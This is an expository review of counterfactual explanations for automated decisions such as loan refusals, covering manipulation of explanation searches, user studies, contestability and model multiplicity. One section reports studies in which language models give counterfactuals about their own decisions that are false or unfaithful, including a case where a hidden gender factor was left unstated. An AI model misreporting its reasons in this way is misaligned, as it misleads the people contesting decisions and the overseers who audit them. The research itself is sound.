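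Step-by-step searches, such as the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, can miss the nearest counterfactual, and their results depend on where they start. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks so that searches starting from people's real records found similarly distant counterfactuals for two groups. For the favoured group, however, starting from a slightly altered record led to a much closer counterfactual. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. The decision-maker could quietly make this change before advising the people it favours, while an auditor who used the real records would see equal treatment.

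The researchers tried four search methods on German credit records and on data about violent crime in American communities. In the most extreme case, the average distance was about 35 for both groups when the search used the real records, but altering the records reduced it 20-fold, to less than 2, for the favoured group. In the other seven tests, the distance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and some were slightly more accurate.

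The experiment shows that such manipulation is possible but gives no evidence that any lender does it. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows which search method the auditor will use, though Slack and colleagues point out that regulators often publish their tests. Adding random noise to the starting records was an effective defence, cutting the 20-fold advantage to 1.2-fold. The manipulated model's accuracy also fell, from 81% to 75%. Methods guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, such as Ustun and colleagues' integer program for linear models, would not be vulnerable to this manipulation.

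### Explanations where interests conflict

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the problem goes beyond deliberate tricks. They accept that explanations computed after a decision can help when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model. But a bank and a customer who disputes a refusal want different things. The customer may also deal with the bank only once, so the bank has little to lose if its explanation is unhelpful.

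On their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for its output that an explanation could get right or wrong. There are only geometric facts about the model, such as which changes to a profile would alter the result. The decision-maker influences which of these facts people hear about by choosing the explanation method, the settings, the model itself and sometimes the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant.

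Bordt and colleagues show how much discretion these choices leave. On German credit records with 20 features, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision. On breast-cancer records, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed just one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. A lender that chooses between two similarly accurate models therefore also chooses which explanations will be available.

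An outside examiner can check whether explanations match the model only by running profiles through it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women on records the examiner chooses. They admit that such tests may resemble explanation methods, but consider it essential that the examiner designs them.

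This is good advice for examiners, but like other system-wide checks it doesn't settle Ana's own case. She may still benefit from a counterfactual because it makes a definite claim, such as that the formula gives 10 points to a profile with £40,000. Somebody can check that claim, although the check can't reveal what the bank left out.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give decision-makers this discretion should forbid opaque models and prefer interpretable ones. Ana's bank already uses a model that anyone could follow, but the bank can still choose among three counterfactuals, so the model's simplicity protects her only if the bank shows her the formula.

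### Counterfactuals that language models give about themselves

Programs that search for counterfactuals usually test each one on the model before reporting it. A decision-maker that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead ask the model what would have changed its answer, but the reply may be fluent and still be false.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task used only two to four features, so the researchers could get a prediction for every possible profile (1,600 to 1,936 per task) and find the smallest change that would alter each prediction. They then asked the models for counterfactuals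 and tested these in new conversations.

| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that changed the answer (income task, average of all models) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Counterfactuals that were the smallest change that worked (average of all models and tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of o3's working counterfactuals (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

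The overshoot is how far a suggested change goes beyond the smallest one that works, as a share of the greatest distance between any two profiles. When o3 had to describe a house that it would value above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house the task allowed. This is like telling Ana that the bank would have approved her with a salary of £200,000, 20 years in the job and no debts, which is true but useless. Asking for the smallest change often produced one that was too small, like telling her that £2,000 more income would have been enough when it wouldn't. She might get the raise, apply again and be rejected.

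Mayne and colleagues looked for why the models' counterfactuals failed. The reasoning models they tested could compare distances almost perfectly, so arithmetic was not the main problem. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time, so inconsistency was not the main problem either. They also read 30 samples of another model's written reasoning and found no attempt to predict its own answers. Explicitly instructing it to do so raised its success rate on the house task only from 21% to 23%.

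These models are now more than a year old, and larger ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested whether ten open models of different sizes could edit texts so that their own answers would change. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged how two sentences relate logically. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. When the models identified the key evidence before editing, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but did not consistently succeed more often, so an explanation can look more sensible to a person without being a better guide to the model.

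More recent models have done fairly well on a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They asked for ordinary explanations instead of counterfactuals, and measured whether an explanation helped other models predict the first model's answer about a similar case. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, most of which differed in at most two features, and calculated:

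gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer produced gains only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. Models therefore seem to have some access to information about their own behaviour, but most of the benefit comes from information that another model could also supply.

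Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Someone contesting a decision would want to know about a hidden factor like this. Such cases were not the general pattern, though. In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex, race or age.

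A lender could test each of a language model's counterfactuals in a new conversation and discard the ones that fail. This would remove most of the false ones, but the lender could still choose which true ones to give.

### Limiting the choice

Giving people several diverse counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, makes it harder to hide an important factor. But a bank with more than 100 to choose from could give Ana five that differ from one another and still leave out the one she needs.

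Scientists guard against p-hacking by registering their analysis before they see the results. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh discuss an equivalent for explanations, in which the rule for selecting them is fixed in advance. The bank could then no longer mention income to people who seem likely to complain and debts to everyone else. An auditor could also rerun the rule on a sample of refusals and compare the results with the letters the bank sent.

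A bank might still choose a rule because of its effects. Hinns and colleagues describe a fictional case in which one standard distance measure reveals that gender affected the decision and another conceals it. A regulator would therefore need to write or approve the rule. Following Huang and Grote's test, it could require decision-makers to report any forbidden feature whose change would have reversed the decision, even if a smaller change to something else would also have done so. Decision-makers would probably respond by removing such features from their models. That would be a good result, but other features can act as proxies for them, as postcodes can for race in segregated cities.

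Outside auditors can look for these substitutes if they can run profiles of their choice through the model. Slack and colleagues' results suggest that auditors should also use several search methods and starting points, and should not rely on the decision-maker's explanations as evidence of fairness.

Huang and Grote would let affected people choose some of the questions through what-if access. If Ana knew she had paid off her debt, she could ask what the decision would have been without it, even if the bank preferred to explain something else. But she would think to ask only if she knew the bank counted debts, so she would also need a list of the features it uses.

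## What people understand and do when given a counterfactual

A true and relevant counterfactual is useful to Ana only if she can understand and use it. If the bank tells her that £10,000 more income would have been enough, she may feel that she understands the refusal. She may still be unable to predict what the bank would decide about someone with an income of £35,000 and three years in the job, and she may not choose a sensible next step. Experiments have measured people's sense of understanding, their predictions and their choices, and an explanation that improves one often leaves another unchanged.

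### Predicting what the model will decide

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. They randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or counterfactuals with a range for each feature. A single counterfactual for Ana would give an income of £40,000, while one with a range might give £40,000 to £60,000.

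Participants first saw the model's prediction and the explanation, then estimated the true price. Those shown ranges came closer to the true price than those shown no explanation, while single counterfactuals and importance scores made no significant difference. When the researchers then removed the predictions and explanations and asked participants what the model would predict for other houses, no group did better than the rest.

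Röber and colleagues treat the more accurate price estimates as a sign that people understood the model better, but someone can also estimate a price well by staying close to a good prediction on the screen. People shown ranges were also more willing to let the model decide for them. No kind of explanation helped in the test without predictions, which is closer to what Ana would need to do. The researchers also call ranges clearly superior, although the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant.

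In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), counterfactuals slightly improved people's predictions. The experiment's 127 participants learned about an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, weight, sex, drinking time, and whether the person had eaten. Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, with feedback after each, and then in 40 more without feedback. During the first 40, one group received counterfactuals, for instance that drinking 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. A second group read that John was over the limit *because* he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit.

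| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal ("because") | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group gave about two more correct answers in every 40 than the control group, and did not differ significantly from the causal group. With practice, all the groups got better at using sex and whether the person had eaten, but not at using units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find advice easier to understand if it describes a change from "bad" to "good" credit instead of from 3.4 to 4.6. Most of the factors Ana's bank uses are numerical, which is the harder kind.

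*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect in a study of mock loan decisions. The researchers gave 252 people either single counterfactuals or ranges, presented as a table, a sentence or a diagram. Participants answered 12 questions about which change would get an application approved, whether the model would approve a new application, and which small change would be most likely to reverse an approval. People given ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for people given single counterfactuals. The format did not significantly affect understanding, though people given diagrams finished about two minutes sooner than people given sentences.

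In this study, the explanation stayed in view while people answered, so those with ranges could often check whether the new figures fell inside them. In the house-price study, participants had to remember what they had learned about the model and apply it to new cases. Ranges therefore seem to help people read a specific piece of advice, but there is little evidence that they teach people how the model works. VanNostrand and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results don't show whether single counterfactuals were better than no explanation.

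Of the 125 people who received single counterfactuals, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the recommended one. That is risky near a threshold. If Ana earned £39,000 instead of £40,000, she would score 9.8 and the bank would still refuse her. An applicant might also infer that the advice still holds if her income rises beyond the recommended figure, or when she is two years older (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026). Ana would be right about income, because her score always rises with income under her bank's formula, but Cheon and colleagues found a model that could refuse someone for going further than necessary.

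### Feeling that one understands

Participants in the alcohol study trusted counterfactuals more than causal explanations and found them more satisfying, although both were about equally useful for predicting the app's output. Warren and colleagues worry that this gap could lead people to trust a system without knowing how it works. Their own results are only weak evidence of this, because satisfaction and trust were not significantly higher with counterfactuals than with no explanation. An earlier study they describe, of an app that recommended insulin doses, is more troubling. People who received contrastive rules reported understanding the app better, but they predicted its advice no better than other participants and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

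*ACTER* (2024) found a similar gap with simulated driving. Participants saw a car crash and an explanation of it. They rated counterfactuals about the car's earlier actions as more useful, detailed and actionable than explanations they could not act on, but were no better at identifying or correcting the failure when given the counterfactuals.

Counterfactuals can also improve people's predictions without reliably making them more confident, as in an experiment by Wang and Yin described in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025). In the mock-loan study, people who felt they understood more did tend to score higher. Felt understanding and confidence together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, though part of that may only reflect that ranges raised all three.

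An explanation that makes sense to people may still be false. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, recruited 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their education, job and working hours, and two weeks later learned that a fictional lender had refused them. Each then rated five sets of changes that would supposedly have secured the loan. Some found very small changes unconvincing. One asked "That's it?" when the only change was from a junior college degree to a university degree. Others accepted long lists of changes as proof of their own shortcomings, and one wrote about realising "how much I'm not enough".

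The fictional lender refused everyone under a fixed rule because the loan was too large for their income, which was not among the 16 facts. The people in the comparison profiles did earn more, but the rule did not depend on the listed differences. Participants who blamed their careers or education had therefore accepted a false explanation. The researchers designed the study to measure how people respond to larger and smaller changes, not to test whether they detect false explanations, but it shows how readily some refused applicants may blame themselves.

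People also notice when an explanation leaves out the reason for a rule. In the mock-loan study, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the model wanted particular values, especially when it recommended borrowing more. One found the explanation itself clear but added that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". A few suspected that the lender was predatory. These participants understood the advice but wanted a justification for it, so better wording would not have helped them.

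### Choosing what to do

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to act well without being able to state the rule. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) describes a game in which players fed a pack of aliens a mixture of five plants over 12 rounds and tried to make the pack grow. After every second round, players saw which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest better mixture, following Wachter and colleagues. The other saw only mixtures from the model's training data, which researchers often consider more plausible.

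Among the 74 players whose data were kept, those who received the closest mixtures had larger packs in the last two rounds. Yet they were not significantly better than chance at naming the plants that mattered, and the two groups found the feedback equally useful. This is some of the best evidence for counterfactuals as a substitute for understanding, at least when people can practise. But the players got 12 attempts in under 15 minutes, while Ana might wait eight months for her second. The result also suggests that advice based on profiles resembling real borrowers may be harder to learn from, although Pawelczyk and colleagues found that such advice is more likely to survive a change of model.

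Ana's situation is closer to the one in three experiments by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a model had rejected for paid internships, and chose courses to improve the students' skills before they reapplied. The students risked eviction if this took too long, but the model's inputs did not include this risk. Participants earned a larger bonus for successful plans that took fewer semesters.

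The researchers compared several explanations with "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. Sometimes the timetable allowed students to finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. At other times those courses took three semesters, although a different combination of courses would have been enough after two.

| Explanation compared with reason codes | Successful applications | Semesters when the timetable suited the advice | Semesters when it did not | Share who preferred each |
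|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 people) | 78.5% v 77.2% | 2.00 v 2.08 | 2.90 v 2.47 | 74% v 26% |
| Bar chart of importance (100 people) | 81.0% v 79.2% | 2.09 v 2.06 | 2.62 v 2.52 | 76% v 24% |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | 88.1% v 72.3% | 2.00 v 2.01 | 2.95 v 2.36 | 75% v 25% |

In each cell, the figure for reason codes comes second. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means roughly nine in ten took three. Most people given a counterfactual followed it, even when that put the student's home at risk. People given reason codes more often looked for a compromise, such as improving the second most important skill because its courses started sooner. Giving people two counterfactuals led to more successful applications, and to faster ones if either counterfactual suited the timetable. When neither did, people still tended to follow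 one of them.

Suppose Ana needs the loan within three months, and the bank tells her that eight more months in the job would have been enough. She might give up. If the bank gave her a list that started with repaying her debts, she would see something she could do now, provided she had the savings.

Reason codes had some advantages in these experiments that they may lack in practice. Every skill counted in the applicant's favour, students could improve all of them, and the list ranked them correctly. In the credit models that Cheon and colleagues tested, notices based on importance often named no feature that would help by itself. Upadhyay and colleagues built a conflict between the advice and the timetable, so their results show that counterfactuals can mislead people this way but not how often they do. They argue that the problem would be worse in real life, where more circumstances are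 missing from the model.

In *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, Celar found that counterfactuals helped people make more accurate decisions of their own than causal explanations did, but only when the AI decisions they learned from were correct. This is discouraging for applicants who have received a wrong decision, although making a decision is a different task from finding a mistake in someone else's.

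### Which actions people prefer

Recourse methods usually assume that people want the smallest change, measured by the number of features that differ or by the total distance. In the car-loan study, neither measure predicted whether participants considered a set of changes a reasonable explanation for the refusal. Participants said they were most willing to make the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew by either measure, then levelled off. Tominaga and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. A lender could therefore use distance to rule out excessive demands, but distance would be a poor guide to which of two substantial changes Ana would rather make.

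Taking account of people's preferences seems to help. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) asked annotators to imagine being each of 100 simulated people with stated preferences. They favoured advice from a method that allows for varied preferences in 57% of cases, advice from an established method in 25%, and neither in the rest. They judged 60% of the first method's advice reasonable, against 33% of the other's. These results show that the advice fitted the stated preferences, but they don't show whether anybody would follow it, because the annotators were judging on behalf of invented people.

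*GAM Coach* (2023) presents a browser tool that lets people state their preferences and revise a plan repeatedly. According to Tominaga and colleagues, its user study found that people considered plans actionable when they required fewer changes and gave people more control over them, but the plans did not use participants' own data. With such a tool, Ana could rule out changing jobs and see which options remained. Upadhyay and colleagues consider such a tool promising but note that it may conflict with lenders' wish to keep their rules private, because each new plan reveals a little more about the model.

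### Whether a refusal seems fair

Explanations can also change how fair a decision seems. VanNostrand and colleagues cite two studies in which people perceived decisions as fairest when they received counterfactuals together with feature importance. In another study they cite, counterfactuals made decisions seem more just, but the kind of decision mattered more than the explanation. If a letter makes a mistaken refusal seem fair, Ana may be less likely to appeal, which the bank might welcome. Higher fairness ratings are therefore not evidence that an explanation protects her.

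Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, objects that most such studies treat explanations as ends in themselves. She argues that researchers should study how explanations affect perceived fairness together with people's right to contest decisions. That right may matter in itself. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Evidence that explanations help people find unfair decisions would be more useful for Ana. Warren and colleagues mention one study in which explanations similar to counterfactuals made people better at spotting fairness problems in individual cases.

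### From paid participants to refused applicants

Online experiments are good for comparing explanations, because researchers can assign them at random and know the right answers. They can also expose failures that a method's inventors overlooked. They are less informative about how large an effect would be among a bank's customers. Participants often deal with only four or five features, and researchers discard the data of those who fail attention checks or answer carelessly. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of their 100 players for such reasons. Some bank customers will also skim their letters, but Ana has far more at stake than a ten-cent bonus, and she can take her letter to a friend or a debt adviser.

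Studies that use hypothetical loans cannot show whether people carry out advice, because participants can say they would work longer hours without having to do it. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) said that research on recourse still lacked evaluation with real users, because it would require people who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. The car-loan study came closer than most to a real decision by using participants' real circumstances and making them wait for an answer, but they knew that no loan depended on it.

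Credit-score simulators could provide some of the missing evidence. These tools estimate how a person's score would change if they, for example, repaid a card or took out a loan. Their operators could compare the changes people tried out with the changes they later made, and check whether their scores rose as estimated. However, people who use a simulator are probably more determined than average to improve their credit, so their success would not show that the tool caused it. A lender could get clearer evidence by randomly varying the letters it sends to refused applicants and recording how many reapply, obtain a loan and repay it. It should also record how many ask for a review and turn out to be right, because a letter might increase reapplications partly by persuading people with good grounds for complaint to comply instead.

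## Whether a counterfactual gives grounds to contest a decision

Suppose the debt on Ana's record belongs to another customer with the same name. Without it, she would have scored 12 and got the loan. The bank tells her, truthfully, that £10,000 more income would have been enough. If she gets the raise and reapplies, she will score 10 and the bank will approve her, but the false entry will stay on her file and keep lowering her score by four points.

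The advice is meant for recourse, which treats the refusal as correct. To contest the refusal, Ana needs different information. Two attempts to identify it were published in 2026. Huang and Grote ask which kinds of error a counterfactual can reveal, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a decision-maker to reverse its decision.

### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

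Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that the affected person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" broadly, to include correcting a record or running the application again. The information has to be compelling. They adopt a triggering standard for this, under which the information must show a serious possibility of error, so that somebody has to look at the case again. They distinguish this from an overturn standard, under which the information must be enough to change the decision.

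The counterfactual about Ana's income meets neither standard. A credit report listing no debts in her name would probably meet the triggering standard. To meet the overturn standard, she might need a letter from the other lender confirming that its borrower has a different date of birth.

To keep the problem manageable, Huang and Grote assume that no human takes part in the decision. If a loan officer made the final decision, Ana would also need to know how the officer interpreted her score, because people can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one.

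### Features that people cannot change

Kyle Behm's case shows how much a complaint of discrimination can depend on one counterfactual. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* reports that seven companies rejected him after he applied online for hourly jobs in 2012. The applications included personality tests, which may ask whether people agree with statements such as "I am always happy". According to *The Right to Explanation*, a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. About eighteen months earlier, he had learned that he had bipolar disorder, but he had received no negative feedback about his behaviour in jobs since then.

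Huang and Grote point out that Behm's complaint makes sense only if he would have got an interview with a better test result, because otherwise the test did not cause his rejection. Even if that counterfactual is true, he has to show that his illness lowered his score and that it had too little bearing on the work to justify rejecting him. The statement "if you had been white, you would have got an interview" can be enough by itself to contest a decision, because race is already a forbidden ground.

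Behm never received a counterfactual. Based on the test result, his father, a lawyer, filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The ABA Journal article reports that the agency added the complaints about two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an existing investigation. His evidence was therefore enough to trigger a review, though that does not establish that any of the rejections was unlawful.

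Counterfactuals meant as advice usually leave out features such as race and disability because people cannot change them at will, so they omit the evidence most useful for a complaint of discrimination. Huang and Grote therefore say that nobody can expect a single counterfactual both to advise people and to help them contest a decision.

Checking each forbidden feature separately can miss discrimination. Suppose an employer's model gives extra points only to white men. A black woman would not get those points if she were a white woman or a black man, so the bias shows up only when her race and sex are changed together. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, so two features require 3 checks, five require 31 and ten require 1,023.

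Huang and Grote consider this exponential growth a serious drawback. It matters less when the list of forbidden features is short and the model is fast, since a computer could run 1,023 altered profiles and report only those that reverse the decision. The harder problem is that the same counterfactual can be useful to one person and useless to another. If an applicant had the same test result as Behm but his illness had affected his earlier work, he could not argue as Behm did, and no program could distinguish the two cases from the test result.

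### A pattern that does not fit the person

A model can also use a permissible feature, be accurate overall and still be wrong about someone. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would not have predicted a high risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so diet is a reasonable feature to use. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not apply to him.

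If the model is right about 95% of people, Yaojun has to argue that he is probably among the other 5%. The counterfactual helps by showing which pattern the model applied to him, and so which facts about his health are worth raising. If it had mentioned his sleep instead, he would have had no reason to bring up his blood.

He also has to know how diet, iron, anaemia and fatigue are connected. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that counterfactuals remove the need for expertise. They also doubt that anyone could automate the choice of a helpful counterfactual in such cases, because a person who knew where the model fails would already have tried to fix it.

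### Errors in the record

In their last case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error, old data or a mistake in the formula. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she could calculate that hers was already below it. But errors of this kind tend to be random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick the one that exposes the error.

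Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm that everything is correct. For Ana, the line "open debts: 1" would be more useful than any statement about her income. But people overlook mistakes, so this does not guarantee that every error will be found, contrary to what Huang and Grote say. Aisha could confirm her debts and her income without noticing that the bank had divided them wrongly. The bank would also have to show her the ratio it calculated.

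Wachter and colleagues argued that a counterfactual saves people from checking tens of thousands of items. This helps when a file is that long, but a lender that uses 20 features can print all of them in its letter.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues first define a correct decision by the decision-maker's own principles, then ask what would prove an error. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it decides correctly, in the normative sense, if it lends to someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Refusing Ana is normatively incorrect if she would have repaid.

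Nobody can observe that in advance, so they also define a second standard. A decision is epistemically correct if it is the one that the person's true features justify at the bank's threshold:

approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with the true profile x repays, and τ is the threshold. The bank has only its model's estimate of p(x) and the recorded profile, and an error in either can make its decision epistemically incorrect.

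A decision can be correct in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose the threshold is a 70% chance of repayment, and people with Ana's true profile repay 60% of the time. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, although 60 out of every 100 would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

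| Level | What is wrong in Ana's case | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic | Her true features justified approval | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision would be wrong for some profile close to hers | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition |
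| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability is off for some profile close to hers | A measure of feature importance that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Most models make errors somewhere near most people, so the two lower levels say little about whether the decision at hand was right.

### Why a surprising counterfactual proves only an error nearby

In one of their examples, from German credit records, a model refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This conflicts with the common intuitions that almost identical people should get the same decision and that asking for more should not improve one's chances.

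Suppose the first intuition is right in this case, so both requests deserved the same answer. The model answered them differently, so it was wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The correct response might be to approve the smaller loan or to refuse the larger one as well.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with an artificial case. Each person has a single feature between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank should approve people above 0.5. A bad model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 learns that the model would have approved them at 0.26. They are right to find the model unreliable, but its error here is approving people at 0.26, since the bank should refuse applicants at both values.

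The German applicant illustrates such conflicts but does not show how common they are. The researchers picked the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants, and used a decision tree they had let grow without limit. A careful lender would not use this tree, which was 68% accurate on records in which 70% of people were good risks. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

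The result matters even if Ana needs only enough evidence for a review. If the suspicion raised by a nearby error were enough to trigger one, nearly everyone the bank refuses could demand a review, and the trigger would no longer separate strong complaints from weak ones. The intuition about similar people is also least reliable where counterfactuals are closest, because any rule with a threshold, even a perfect one, treats someone just below it differently from someone just above it. Ana's bank would refuse a score of 9.98 and approve a score of 10, and that small gap is no evidence of a mistake. A change in the wrong direction, such as a larger loan being easier to get, is better evidence.

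Counterfactuals about forbidden features do meet the triggering standard. The employer's model would have accepted Kenji had he been white, and he has to show only that his race made a difference, not that the model misjudged his ability. The standard also helps Yaojun if the counterfactual leads him to mention his thalassemia. It doesn't help Ana as long as the bank gives her counterfactuals about her income. The lower standard therefore makes the right counterfactual sufficient for a review, but someone still has to find that counterfactual.

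A review also accomplishes nothing if the bank responds to Ana's complaint by running the same record through the same model, because it will get 8 again.

### When equally good models disagree

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough to reverse a decision is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement among equally accurate models that can also make advice fail. It arises because developers make many choices, such as the random number that starts the training, that neither the data nor their knowledge of lending settles. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it picked, that model's prediction about Ana is no better justified than the others'.

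Suppose the bank trains 20 such models on the same data, and six of them would approve her. There are two possibilities. If approval is the correct decision, the 14 models that refuse her are wrong, which is 70%. If refusal is correct, the six that approve her are wrong, which is 30%. Either way, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. In general:

chance of error ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

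For Ana, min(0.3, 0.7) gives an estimated lower bound of 30%. The calculation assumes that her record is accurate and that the models are a random sample of those the bank's process could have produced.

This figure describes the process of picking a model, before anyone knows which one the bank will use. It is not the chance that the bank was wrong to refuse Ana. Once the bank has refused her, we know that the bank's model is one of those that refuse her. If refusal was the correct decision, that model was right about her, no matter how many others would have made a mistake.

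The bound is also a poor guide to reversal because it doesn't depend on whether most models approve or refuse the applicant. It would still be 30% if 14 models approved Ana and six refused her, although her complaint would then be much stronger. It also can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. With six approvals out of 20, the bank could reply that most of its models agree with the decision. Multiplicity therefore seems better suited to triggering a review. To reverse the decision, the bank would need a further rule, such as giving applicants the benefit of the doubt when the models are divided.

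Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, propose a rule of that kind. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built a set of similarly accurate scoring rules. They suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of these rules assigns. A bank that did the same would approve Ana, because at least one of its models does. However, adding a model can increase the number of people approved but never reduce it, so the bank would have to decide how many models to train, and it would accept more defaults.

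They also found that the models agreed with one another far more than in the theoretical worst case, so the existence of many good models does not mean that most decisions are arbitrary. However, all their models were simple scoring rules in which each feature could only raise or only lower the predicted risk, and less restricted models might disagree more.

With moderate effort, a lender can find out how much its own models disagree about an applicant. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a "conflict ratio" that measures this disagreement for each person, and argue that retraining the model several times is enough to estimate it. They want developers to give this information to the organisations that use a system. Ana's bank would then learn that her case was doubtful, but Ana would know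 only if the bank told her.

Disagreement among models matters less if a person makes the final decision and would have decided the same way whichever model was used. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, notes that researchers have rarely tested whether differences between models affect the decisions people make with them.

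Multiplicity would not help Ana with her namesake's debt. Both of the bank's formulas give a refusal based on the false record, and both would give an approval without the debt. Models can all produce the same wrong result when they are given the same bad data.

### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

Wrong data is the clearest ground for reversing a decision. If Ana can prove that the debt is not hers, and the model approves her corrected profile, then the bank's refusal was epistemically incorrect. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this by assuming that the model decides correctly for every profile. No real model does, but the bank can hardly reject Ana's complaint by arguing that its own model is unreliable.

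Ana has to show both that the record is wrong and that the error changed the decision. If the bank's only error were recording her start date a month late, correcting it would raise her score to 8.25 and she would still not get the loan. To let people check whether an error changed the decision, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend what-if access, the right to put a limited number of altered inputs to the model and see the result. Ana could enter her profile with no debts and find that it passes.

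The last kind of evidence consists of relevant facts that the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student whose professor accuses her of cheating. If she produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts, the professor will take them into account, even though the original suspicion was reasonable. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

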